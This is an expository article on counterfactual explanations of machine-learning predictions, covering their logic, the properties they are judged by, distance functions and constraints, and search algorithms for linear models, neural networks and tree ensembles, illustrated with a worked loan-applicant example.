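# Counterfactual explanations of machine-learning predictions: how they are generated, when they are causally valid, and how they are built from concepts

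## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning prediction is a statement that if certain input values had been different, the model would have given a different, specified output. The model can be any program that has learned from past cases to assign a score or class to a new case, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a credit application, or "adult" or "harmless" for a web page. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the now-standard example. A lender refuses an applicant whose annual income is £30,000 and tells her, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." She learns one change that would have reversed the decision, but not how the model calculated it, which may involve millions of interdependent numbers. Wachter and colleagues consider this an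 advantage because hardly any layperson could use such knowledge.

### The general form and the closest world

The loan sentence follows a template: "The model returned score p because certain variables V had the values v₁, v₂, …; if V had had the values v₁′, v₂′, …, and every other variable had stayed the same, the model would have returned p′." If f is the model and x is the factual input, meaning the actual input whose prediction needs explaining, then the explanation gives a second input x′ that differs from x only in V, with f(x) = p and f(x′) = p′.

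The condition that the other variables stay the same matters because a counterfactual in ordinary speech can become false when something is added to its if-part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses a match that would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. The same is true of counterfactuals about loans. An applicant who reaches £45,000 but also misses three card payments cannot hold the lender to its original statement, because that statement covered only a file identical to hers in everything but income.

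Wachter and colleagues took the template for counterfactual explanations from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows p only if she would not have believed p had p been false. The paper adapts this condition by using a different fact, q: the person would not have believed p had q been false. In that case q explains the belief, even if q is a bad reason for it. If someone believes a stranger is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn, citing the star sign correctly explains the belief but gives no information about who deserves trust. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a model's score identifies what the score depended on, whether or not that dependence makes sense. Stating the explanation requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

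Many inputs would have produced the other score. An income of £450,000, for example, would also have secured the loan. The template therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. Wachter and colleagues propose changing the values as little as possible, so that x′ represents the "closest possible world" in which the model returns p′. The phrase goes back to David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), which opens with the example that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Lewis takes this to mean that kangaroos topple over in situations where they have no tails and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that difference allows. Robert Stalnaker had published a similar analysis in 1968. On both accounts, a counterfactual is true if the then-part is true in the most similar worlds where the if-part is true.

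In machine learning, a search for an explanation starts from the desired consequence (the loan) and looks for the nearest change that brings it about, whereas Lewis starts from a given if-part (no tails) and asks what follows in the nearest worlds. Two disputes about similarity also carry over. Stalnaker allowed at most one closest world, whereas Lewis's ordering permits ties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains. For a lender, £15,000 more income and £6,000 less debt may count as equally small changes, in which case both explanations are correct and the model provides no reason to prefer either. Lewis also denied that a closest world must exist. If a model approves every income strictly above £44,000, an applicant who earns less has no closest approved income, since £44,010 is nearer than £44,100 and there is always a nearer one, so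 in practice a search stops when it is near enough.

A distance function measures how near one input is to another, and Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of function to the particular case. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals rather than only the closest, because the closest may involve a fact that the applicant cannot change, even when a slightly more distant one involves a fact within her control.

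The idea had precursors in early rule-based systems, which justified a recommendation by listing its preconditions, for instance that a tax cut was appropriate because inflation was high and the country ran a trade deficit. Wachter and colleagues point out that this amounts to two counterfactuals, one for each precondition. The closest precursor in machine learning is *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, who worked on a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. They define an explanation as a set of words in a document whose deletion changes the document's class, where deleting only some of them does not. For one page the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult"; without those six words, the classifier no longer labels the page adult. As Wachter and colleagues note, this deletion method does not extend easily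 to adding words or to quantities such as income, and their template covers both.

### Six properties

Any input that changes the decision fits the template, even if it is useless. Researchers therefore judge counterfactuals by other properties as well. To illustrate these, suppose an applicant is 24, earns £30,000, owes £8,000 on credit cards and has been in her job for a year.

*Validity* means that the changed input gets the target output from the model. If the lender runs her file again with £45,000 in the income field and the model approves it, the counterfactual is valid; if the model still rejects it, the sentence in her letter was false. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish weak and strong validity. Weak validity requires only that the new values flip this applicant's decision. Strong validity requires that no input containing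 those values gets the old decision, so that nobody with an income of £45,000 is refused, however large her debts. They prove that no method can always return an explanation, build it entirely from values the applicant does not already have, and guarantee strong validity. By their analysis, nearly all existing methods produce reasons that suffice for one particular input, so the applicant's letter does not show that someone else with an income of £45,000 would be approved.

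*Proximity* is how close the changed input is to the factual one under a stated distance measure. Raising her income to £45,000 is a closer counterfactual than raising it to £60,000. Comparing an extra £15,000 of income with three more years in the job is harder, because someone has to decide how much income counts as equal to one year in the job.

An explanation is *sparse* if it changes few features. Suppose the model would also have approved her with an income of £41,000, card debt of £7,000 and two years in the job. Under some distance measures, these three modest changes together are closer to her actual application than the single jump in income, but they are less sparse because the loan sentence changes only one feature. Wachter and colleagues want sparse explanations because people find them easier to take in. Martens and Provost's deletion sets are sparse in a weaker sense: no word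 in the set is superfluous, but a different set might be shorter.

*Plausibility* is how closely the changed input resembles cases that could occur. Researchers usually judge it by the input's closeness to the data distribution. A 24-year-old applicant with twenty years in her present job is implausible, even if the model would approve her. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) includes plausibility in the definition, so an input counts as an explanation only if it lies in the plausible part of the input space.

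*Actionability* is whether the person could carry out the changes. The applicant can pay off £3,000 of card debt, so that change is actionable. A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. For example, a 34-year-old applicant with her income is plausible, but she cannot become 34 by next month.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on. For example, a method might raise an applicant's income and, to keep the profile realistic, also move her to a postcode where people with that income tend to live. If the model approves the new profile because of the postcode, and the higher income had no effect, a letter that mentions only income is unfaithful, even though the profile is valid, plausible and close. Detecting this requires changing the postcode and the income separately, because a test of the combined change shows only that the output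 flips.

### What people want it for

How much each property matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for a person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to get a different one in future. Martens and Provost also consider the people who build and run the system, who need to find its faults.

A counterfactual meant to help someone understand a decision has to answer the question they were asking. Karimi and colleagues draw on social-science research which found that "why was I refused?" usually means "why was I refused rather than accepted?", and a nearby profile that the model accepts answers that question. Whether the person can act on the counterfactual hardly matters for this purpose. An applicant who is told "If you had been 27, you would have got the loan" learns something true and important about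 her refusal, although all she can do is wait.

To contest a decision, a person needs a counterfactual that points to an error in their file. If a loan applicant's letter says she was refused because her income is £30,000, and she in fact earns £45,000, she has grounds to complain. The counterfactual does not have to describe a change she could make, because only the record needs correcting. The error could also be a default that belongs to someone with the same name. Wachter and colleagues observe that a person who does not know which data a decision depended on may have to check tens of thousands of entries. The closest counterfactual may not help, because it may involve a different entry from the faulty one.

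To change a future decision, an applicant needs a change that she can make and that the lender will still honour when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could bind itself by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a fixed period. Karimi and colleagues sharply separate this aim from understanding a decision. They study recourse, the actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and ask both which profile would have got the loan and what the applicant could have done to acquire it. The lender's model alone is enough to answer the first question, but the second also requires a causal model of how her circumstances influence one another. For example, a new job that brings the higher income also resets her years of employment to zero. In 2020 they found that the vast majority of published methods supplied only profiles,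 without the actions an applicant would need to take to reach them.

A developer looking for faults wants the counterfactual that an applicant would find most baffling. Suppose the model would approve a refused application if only the entry for the applicant's web browser changed. This is poor financial advice, but the developer can use it to decide where to look, even if the applicant could not make the change. An odd counterfactual does not prove a fault, however. In Martens and Provost's example, a classifier treated the word "welcome" as a sign of adult content. It had picked up a real regularity, because such sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. On another page, an equally odd word might have exposed a bad training set, and the developer would have to investigate to tell the cases apart.

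### What the statement leaves out

A counterfactual explanation describes one way the output depends on the input, without giving the model's logic. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to know how a system works in general. Feature attribution, the other common way of explaining single predictions, scores how much each feature contributed. A refusal might come with a large negative score for income and a small one for age. A counterfactual instead names a particular change that would have reversed the decision, which the scores do not show.

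A counterfactual explanation can leave out a feature that the model uses, and readers can easily misread the omission, especially when the feature is race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Models trained on this data are known to pick up a bias against black students. The researchers then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, the explanations changed both the exam score and race. One of them would have needed to score 33.5 instead of 28 and to be white. For the three white students, the explanations changed only the exam score.

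All five explanations came from the same network. A white student who read only her own might wrongly conclude that race played no part, because it would not mention race. One of the three white students had a prediction well below average, and being black would presumably have lowered it further, so the smallest change that raised it would not involve race. With distance functions like the ones used here, although a counterfactual that changes race shows that the person's treatment depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

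Evidence that a decision depends on race does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination, since there may be a justification. One person's explanation also cannot show how the model treats a whole group. To uncover systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis over explanations of individual decisions, including the counterfactual explanations they propose.

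## Stating the search: target, distance and constraints

A program that looks for a counterfactual needs a numerical version of "the smallest change that gets the other answer". Wachter and colleagues supplied one in 2017, and many later methods are variations on it. Among all candidate inputs x′, the search looks for the one that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the target output. The first term measures how far the model's output is from y′, and d measures how far the candidate x′ is from the factual input x. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If λ is small, the minimum is reached by leaving the input unchanged and missing the target. The procedure therefore finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. This search is similar to training a neural network, except that it adjusts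 the input instead of the model's weights.

### One applicant, several distances

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1.5

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves any score of 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores −0.9. If she changes only one feature, she needs either an income of 39 or a debt of 7.5. Both counterfactuals are valid, so the distance function decides which one she hears about.

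The L1 or Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes. On the raw numbers, changing her debt gives a distance of 4.5 and changing her income gives 9, so the search returns the debt change. That result depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands, the same pay rise would give a distance of 0.9, and the search would return the income change instead.

Wachter and colleagues remove the units by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income in the data. If the MADs are 10 for income and 3 for debt, the income change has a distance of 9/10 = 0.9 and the debt change has a distance of 4.5/3 = 1.5, so changing income gives the closer counterfactual.

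The L2 or Euclidean distance squares the changes before adding them, and the L∞ distance counts only the largest one. Both spread the change over the two features:

| Distance | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| L1, unscaled | 30 | 7.5 |
| L1, divided by MAD | 39 | 12 |
| L2, unscaled | 31.8 | 8.4 |
| L2, divided by MAD | 36.6 | 10.8 |
| L∞, divided by MAD | 35.6 | 10.3 |

L1 changes a single feature here because every MAD of change adds the same amount to the distance. One MAD of extra income adds 1 point to the score, while one MAD less debt adds only 0.6, so changing income alone reaches the target with the least distance. Squaring makes the first small change to any feature add almost nothing to the distance and later changes add more, which favours small changes to several features. Wachter and colleagues chose L1 partly because it tends to give sparse answers, and chose the MAD over the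 more usual standard deviation because a few extreme cases hardly affect it.

Neither choice measures how much effort a change would take. A MAD of 10 means incomes vary a lot among the people in the data, but it is no evidence that this applicant can earn another £9,000. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) finds that L1- and L2-style distances are still the most common, and argues that a cost function chosen on purely algorithmic grounds may not capture what a change involves for the person making it.

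### How close is close enough

With MAD-weighted L1 distance and a target score of 0, the effect of λ in this example can be worked out by hand. At λ = 0.5, the best candidate is the applicant's own file, unchanged. At λ = 1, the best candidate has an income of 34 and a score of −0.5. The income rises to 38.5 at λ = 10 and to 38.95 at λ = 100, where the score is −0.005. The score approaches the threshold without reaching it, so this lender would still refuse her. A practical search has to aim slightly past the threshold or check the final answer. When Wachter and colleagues asked what would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, the explanations they published had scores of 0.51.

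The squared term can also cause the opposite problem. If the model outputs a probability of approval and the target is 1, the search continues well past 0.5, where the decision flips. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced it with a hinge loss, a penalty that falls to zero once the output is past the decision threshold by a set margin. For approval the penalty is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score before its conversion to a probability. If we treat the lender's score as s, the applicant's penalty starts at 1.9 and drops to 1 at the approval threshold and to 0 at a score of 1, after which raising the score further does not reduce it. In the examples Mothilal and colleagues inspected, other losses had pushed incomes to the maximum, but the hinge loss did not.

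### The law-school experiment

The law-school explanations came from the last of three distances that Wachter and colleagues tried. One of the two black students had an exam score of 28 and an earlier grade average of 3.3. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. The three distances gave her these counterfactuals, each written as grade average, exam score, race:

| Distance | Race free to take any value | Race restricted to 0 or 1 |
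|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, unnormalised | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Squared L2, normalised by standard deviation | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| L1, divided by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

A grade average of 5.3 is impossible on a scale that ends at about 4. The unnormalised distance favours it because grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens. Two extra grade points add 2² = 4 to the squared distance, whereas the 5.5 exam marks in the bottom row would add about 30. Under the same distance, another student's grade average rose to 8.4 and a third student's fell to −1.6. Normalising brought the grades back into range, and MAD-weighted L1 left the original grades unchanged.

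The fractional races have a different cause. The optimiser treats every feature as a continuous number, so it may return a race of 0.4 or −0.3, even though race is coded only as 0 or 1. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would rule out −0.3 but still allow 0.4. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept whichever answer was closer to the original input.

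Running a separate search for each combination of values takes only two runs for one yes-or-no feature, but 1,024 for ten, so later methods handle categories inside the search. Mothilal and colleagues give each category its own number between 0 and 1, add a heavy penalty unless the numbers for a feature sum to 1, and pick the category with the largest number at the end.

### Distances for mixed data

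The distance must also include changes in categories. Dividing by the MAD fails for many categories because the MAD is zero whenever more than half the cases share one value, as with a "has defaulted" flag that is 0 for most borrowers. A common remedy is to divide each change in a quantity by that quantity's MAD, count 1 for each category that changes, and add the results. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a small table of houses where the MAD is 1 for bedrooms and 608.5 for square feet, so one extra bedroom adds as much to the distance as 608.5 extra square feet.

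Gower's distance (1971) puts the differences between feature values on a scale from 0 to 1. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) computes it by dividing each numerical change by the feature's range (maximum minus minimum), counting each changed category as 1, and averaging over all features. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) replaces ordered categories, such as education levels, with ranks and treats the ranks as numbers.

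A single extreme value can change the range more easily than the MAD. Suppose incomes in the lender's data span 100 and debts span 30. Before averaging, the applicant's income change has a distance of 9/100 = 0.09 and her debt change has a distance of 4.5/30 = 0.15, so the explanation she receives is about income. If one new borrower with a debt of 60 doubles the span of debts, the distance for the debt change falls to 0.075 and the explanation is about debt instead, although neither the applicant's file nor the model has changed.

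Counting every changed category as 1 is also crude, because moving from renting to owning a home then adds as much distance as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance on how common each category is, but rejected the idea because a new degree is hard to get however many people have one. They kept the simple count and suggested letting users set their own weights. *ElliCE* (2026) also includes an optional weight for each category to reflect how hard it is to change. No standard has emerged. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists half a dozen families of distance in use and notes that the choice significantly affects the results.

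### Ruling changes out

A distance penalizes changes but doesn't rule them out. If the smallest change under that distance that leads to approval is making the applicant six years younger, the search will return it. Constraints can exclude such changes by restricting which x′ the search may consider.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) gives each feature of each person a set of permitted changes. A feature is immutable if the only permitted change is zero, as with place of birth. It is conditionally immutable if this is true only for some people. For example, people who have a degree cannot lose it, but others can earn one. Features such as age can change in only one direction. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) adds rules about the values features can take, alone or in combination. The number of bank accounts must be a whole number, and if "married" changes from 0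 to 1, "single" must change from 1 to 0. These rules do not capture how changing one feature causes another to change, which requires a causal model.

The distance function can also depend on the direction of a change. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) uses separate weights for raising and lowering a feature, so a search can penalize taking on debt differently from paying it off.

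Sometimes no counterfactual satisfies the constraints. A pensioner with a fixed income of 12 who applies to the same lender scores 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 even with no debt, so no permitted change gets her the loan. For linear models like this one, the 2018 method can certify that no such change exists, which is useful to know before a lender deploys a model. *Prediction without Preclusion* warns that other methods may return no action because they stopped searching too early, or may return one that breaks the constraints.

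Freezing a feature helps people who want to act on an explanation, but it hinders those who want to know which features affect the model's output. Had Wachter and colleagues frozen race, none of the students' explanations could have shown that the network used it. Mothilal and colleagues encountered the same conflict with a model trained on American bail data. One defendant's counterfactuals showed that the model would have favoured his release had he been Caucasian. That information is useful to an auditor, although the defendant could not act on it.

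### Asking for several explanations at once

The three nearest counterfactuals may be near-copies of each other, so listing them might not give an applicant the variety that Wachter and colleagues recommend. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for k counterfactuals together. It minimises their average hinge loss, plus λ₁ times their average distance from the factual input, minus λ₂ times a diversity score.

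To calculate the diversity score, DiCE builds a k × k matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + the distance between them), and takes the matrix's determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance D, the score is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². Identical counterfactuals score 0, and the score approaches 1 as they move apart.

If distance is the average of the two MAD-scaled differences, the loan applicant's two single-feature options, an income of 39 or a debt of 7.5, have a diversity score of 0.79. Replacing the second option with a near-copy of the first, an income of 38 and a debt of 11.5, lowers the score to 0.22. The near-copies are closer to her file on average (0.47 against 0.60), but with the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the varied pair has the lower total, so DiCE ranks it higher.

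On four datasets covering income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers asked for ten. Simpler methods produced more duplicates as the number requested rose. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the factual input, however, because a varied set has to include more distant points.

Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, use the same determinant in a method called DANCE, which they compared with seven others on 140 datasets. DiCE and the 2017 method both produced significantly more diverse counterfactuals than DANCE, even though the 2017 method has no diversity term and was simply run three times. The 2017 method also ranked at the low end for plausibility. A high diversity score may therefore mean only that the counterfactuals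 are scattered, and some of them may not describe any real person.

### Which requirements can hold together

Some requirements conflict whatever distance or solver is used. For models whose features take finitely many values, Amgoud and Cooper state nine requirements as axioms and find seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every model and input. All seven include Success, the requirement that the method always return at least one explanation. The table lists what conflicts with Success.

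| Cannot be guaranteed alongside Success | Reason |
|---|---|
| Only new values, and nobody with those values gets the old decision | Some inputs have no such set of values |
| Only values the input already has, and substituting them flips the decision | Substituting them changes nothing |
| A non-empty explanation made only of values the input has and only of values it lacks | The two demands contradict each other |
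| Only values the input has, and changing all of them flips the decision whatever the replacements | Some replacements may leave the decision as it was |
| A non-empty explanation made only of values shared by every input with that decision | There may be no shared value |
| The same non-empty explanation for everyone with that decision, using values each already has | Again, there may be no shared value |
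| The same non-empty explanation for everyone with that decision, using values new to each | Between them, they may already have every value |

Every other combination of axioms is compatible, except those that contradict simple implications, such as strong validity entailing weak validity. A search for the nearest counterfactual satisfies exactly three of the axioms (success, new values only, and weak validity), whichever distance it uses. Changing the distance from L2 to MAD-weighted L1 therefore gives the applicant a different explanation of the same logical type.

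Success and strong validity are also compatible if the explanation may repeat values the applicant already has. "Income 39 and debt 12" guarantees approval at the invented lender, though the explanation is longer because it includes her current debt. "Income 39" alone would not be enough, because someone with that income and a debt of 20 would be refused.

Actionability is not among the nine axioms, but Amgoud and Cooper note that imposing it can make a method violate Success. In the pensioner's case, a lender can always give her a counterfactual if the search may alter her income, but not if the search is restricted to changes she can make.

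## Search algorithms for tabular data

The choice of search algorithm is limited by access to the model. A lender's developers can read every weight in its model, but an outside auditor may only be able to submit invented applications and record the model's outputs. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-dependent methods, which use a model's gradients or tree structure, from model-agnostic methods, which use only its outputs.

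The choice of algorithm also depends on the guarantee the user needs. A developer looking for unusual model behaviour may need only a valid counterfactual. An applicant told that they needed another £9,000 of income may want to know whether £5,000 would have been enough, and only some algorithms can prove that it would not. Such proofs are easiest for simple models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the search as straightforward for linear models and computationally challenging for deep networks and large tree ensembles.

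### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues minimised their objective by gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the objective changes with each feature. The program starts from a candidate input, computes the gradient there, moves the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. Descent can stop at a poor local minimum, so users usually restart it from several random points and keep the nearest valid result. The method works on any model that has gradients, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision flips or that the answer is the closest one.

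In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how far the 2017 method falls short. They trained neural networks with 2 to 32 layers on four datasets about income, credit and reoffending, and ran ten methods on 9,000 queries. A counterfactual was usable only if it flipped the decision and obeyed constraints, such as leaving a person's age unchanged. With ten restarts, the 2017 method found usable counterfactuals for 93% of queries, but only 37.5% of queries got one within 5% of the shortest distance that any of the ten methods found. On a credit dataset with 23 features, it typically changed 20, and about half of those changes could have been undone without losing the approval.

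DASH, the researchers' own method, also uses gradients but takes larger, calculated steps. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, so each network is linear within each of many regions. Within a region, dividing the gap in the score by the slope gives the distance to the decision boundary. For the linear lender of the previous section, a gap of 0.9 points divided by a slope of 0.1 gives a jump of 9 in income. In a real network, the jump may land in another region with a different slope, so DASH keeps up to 16 promising candidates, repeats the calculation from each for at most ten rounds, and checks every result against the model.

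Pal and colleagues' method gave usable answers to 99.4% of queries and came within 5% of the best distance on 94.6%. Its median time was 0.06 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the 2017 method. Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of the nine methods they compared it with, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap.

The benchmark also included two adversarial attacks, FAB and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that makes a model err. They flipped the decision on at least 90% of the queries in each of the four datasets, but in three of the datasets fewer than 30% of their answers were usable because neither attack accounted for the constraints.

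### Three trees and six regions

Gradient descent does not work on decision trees. In a tree, each case goes left or right at a series of thresholds until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a vote or a score. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees and remain among the strongest predictors for tabular data.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with three trees that have one split each. The first votes yes if income is at least 35, the second if debt is at most 10, and the third if income is at least 45. Two yes votes approve the loan. The applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 12, gets no yes votes. Raising her income to 31 or 34 changes no vote, so the gradient of the model's output is zero at those points. It is zero everywhere else too, except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. The objective's only gradient therefore comes from the distance term,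 which moves every candidate back towards the applicant's original values, however large λ is.

The thresholds do, however, divide all possible applicants into six regions, and the votes are constant within each. It is enough to find the nearest point of each region and compare the costs. With MADs of 10 for income and 3 for debt, the costs are:

| Income | Debt | Yes votes | Nearest point (income, debt) | Cost |
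|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | Over 10 | 0 | (30, 12), her own file | 0 |
| Under 35 | 10 or less | 1 | (30, 10) | 0.67 |
| 35 to under 45 | Over 10 | 1 | (35, 12) | 0.50 |
| 35 to under 45 | 10 or less | 2 | (35, 10) | 1.17 |
| 45 or more | Over 10 | 2 | (45, 12) | 1.50 |
| 45 or more | 10 or less | 3 | (45, 10) | 2.17 |

The cheapest approved point is (35, 10), at 5/10 + 2/3 = 1.17. The single-feature change to an income of 45 costs 1.5.

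Feature Tweaking, an early heuristic, looks for changes one tree at a time, and in this example it would miss the best answer. Satisfying only the first tree or only the second yields one vote, which is not enough to avoid a refusal. Satisfying the third requires an income of 45, which also satisfies the first, so the method would return (45, 12). On real forests of 100 trees, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) found in *Counterfactual Maps* that Feature Tweaking returned no valid counterfactual for 41% to 93% of queries, depending on the dataset.

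### Proving that nothing is closer

Listing every region is impractical for a large forest because the number of regions can grow exponentially with tree depth. Integer programming can find the best counterfactual without listing them all.

The linear case is the simplest. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* gives every permitted change a yes-or-no variable and requires exactly one choice per feature. Suppose the linear lender's applicant needs 0.9 more points and can raise her income by 0, 5 or 10 and pay off 0, 3 or 6 of her debt. A raise of 10 adds 1.0 point with a total change of 1.0 MAD. A raise of 5 with a repayment of 3 adds 1.1 points but is a change of 1.5 MAD, and a repayment of 6 adds 1.2 points but is a change of 2 MAD. The solver returns the smallest sufficient change on the list, which is an income of 40. An income of 39 would have been enough, so a coarse list can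 overstate what she has to do.

With many features, the solver relies on branch and bound. It fixes some choices, calculates a lower bound on the cost of every combination still open, and discards them all if the bound exceeds the best cost found so far. When no combinations remain, the best answer found is provably optimal. If no combination leads to approval, the search proves that too, as in the pensioner's case.

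*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* introduces OCEAN, which applies integer programming to forests. OCEAN adds a yes-or-no variable for each leaf, which makes six for the three-tree lender. The counterfactual must land in exactly one leaf of each tree, its feature values must agree with every split leading to that leaf, and the scores of the chosen leaves must add up to an approval. The solver finds the counterfactual that meets these conditions with the smallest distance from the original case.

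*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by storing only the number of the interval that an income falls in: 0 for incomes under 35, 1 for 35 to 45, and 2 above that. This works because incomes between the same two thresholds always get the same votes. The method then uses constraint programming, which removes values as soon as they become impossible. For example, if the solver tries a no vote from the third tree, income cannot be in interval 2. Approval then requires yes votes from both other trees, which leads directly to (35, 10).

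Satisfiability solvers can also find counterfactuals. MACE, which Karimi and others introduced in 2020, translates the model, the constraints and a distance limit into logical formulas and has a solver determine whether any input satisfies them all. For the three-tree lender, the solver finds an approved input within a distance of 2. It then finds none within 1, one within 1.5, one within 1.25 and none within 1.125. Each check after the first halves the range in which the smallest distance must lie, so eleven of them narrow that range to about a thousandth. But a single check can be slow when the forest is large.

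A related method, published by Raevskaya and Lehtonen in 2025, uses MaxSAT, in which some statements must hold and others can be violated for a penalty. Here "at least two trees vote yes" must hold. Violating "income stays under 35" adds a penalty of 0.5, violating "income stays under 45" adds a further 1.0, and violating "debt stays over 10" adds 0.67. Violating the first and last of these three gets two yes votes with the smallest total penalty, 1.17.

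Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared these approaches on ten datasets, mainly with ensembles of 100 trees. MaxSAT was usually fastest in forests where each tree casts one whole vote. Where trees contribute fractional scores, MaxSAT's formulas become much larger, and constraint programming did best. In those forests, it took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds to find and prove the optimum, depending on the dataset, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of the difference came from setting up each problem, and the solving times alone were very similar. MACE was fastest in one of 3,380 comparisons of configurations and timing measures. Vidal co-authored both OCEAN and the newer method, which makes it less likely that the team handicapped OCEAN.

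### Preparing all the answers in advance

An exact solver starts again for every applicant. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues convert the forest just once into an equivalent set of labelled boxes, like the six regions above but with many regions merged. They store the boxes in a search tree that groups neighbouring ones, and reuse the tree for every applicant. For each applicant, the program searches the nearest groups first and stops when no unsearched group could contain a closer box with the target label. The optimal counterfactual is the nearest point in the closest box with that label.

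They tested the method on five datasets, with forests of 100 trees. The table gives the range across datasets:

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 queries, after preparation | Queries without a valid answer | Distance relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 618–42,983 | None | 1 |
| Counterfactual maps | 1.4–45 | None | 1 |
| LIRE | 0.5–24 | None | 1.1–3.4 |
| Feature Tweaking | 56–732 | 41–93% | 1.0–3.2 |
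| DiCE (sampling version) | 866–1,951 | 1–17% | 1.0–4.8 |

LIRE is a heuristic that searches only regions containing training data. It always finds a valid counterfactual, but on the wheat seeds dataset its counterfactuals were 3.4 times as far from the original inputs as necessary.

Preparing a map took from 0.2 seconds to more than nine minutes. On the diabetes data, where OCEAN took 43 seconds per answer, the map saves time overall from the eleventh explanation onwards. On the breast cancer data, OCEAN took about a second per answer, so the map saves time only after roughly 500 explanations. The lender has to rebuild the map whenever it retrains the model, and extracting the boxes remains the bottleneck for very large forests.

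### Where exact search runs out of time

Integer programming also works for ReLU networks, because a network is linear once the active units are fixed. Each unit needs a binary variable, so the number of possible combinations multiplies with every layer. Pal and colleagues gave an exact solver 60 seconds per query on networks with 64 units in each layer. Under L1 distance, it proved a counterfactual optimal for 94.5% of queries with two layers, 46.8% with four and 31.5% with eight.

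DASH gave usable answers to more than 99% of the same queries in under a tenth of a second. When the solver had established the true optimum, DASH came within 5% of it 99% of the time. It is unknown how close DASH's answers are to the optimum on the queries the solver could not finish.

The solver also proved that four of the cases had no usable counterfactual. DASH, which cannot prove this, found none for them either.

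### Searching with answers alone

Growing Spheres needs only the model's predictions, so an auditor can use it without access to the weights. It samples random points in a thin shell around the factual input, then in larger shells until it finds a point with a different prediction. It takes the nearest such point and restores features to their original values if doing so doesn't change the prediction back.

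Suppose an auditor applies it to the three-tree lender, drawing 1,000 points per shell, with shells 0.2 wide in MAD-weighted L1 distance. The optimum lies in the sixth shell, between 1.0 and 1.2, but the approved corner of that shell is so small that the sample misses it slightly more than half the time. The sample from the seventh shell almost certainly includes an approved point. By then the auditor has submitted 7,000 invented applications, which the lender might notice.

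The more features that must change, the less likely a random direction is to move them all the right way. A quarter of all random directions raise income and lower debt, but if ten features all had to move the right way, only one direction in 1,024 would work. Categorical features cause a separate problem because random sampling treats them as ordinary numbers. In Pal and colleagues' tests, Growing Spheres flipped every decision in the income and reoffending data, but only about half of its answers were usable, mainly because the others contained impossible category values or broke other constraints.

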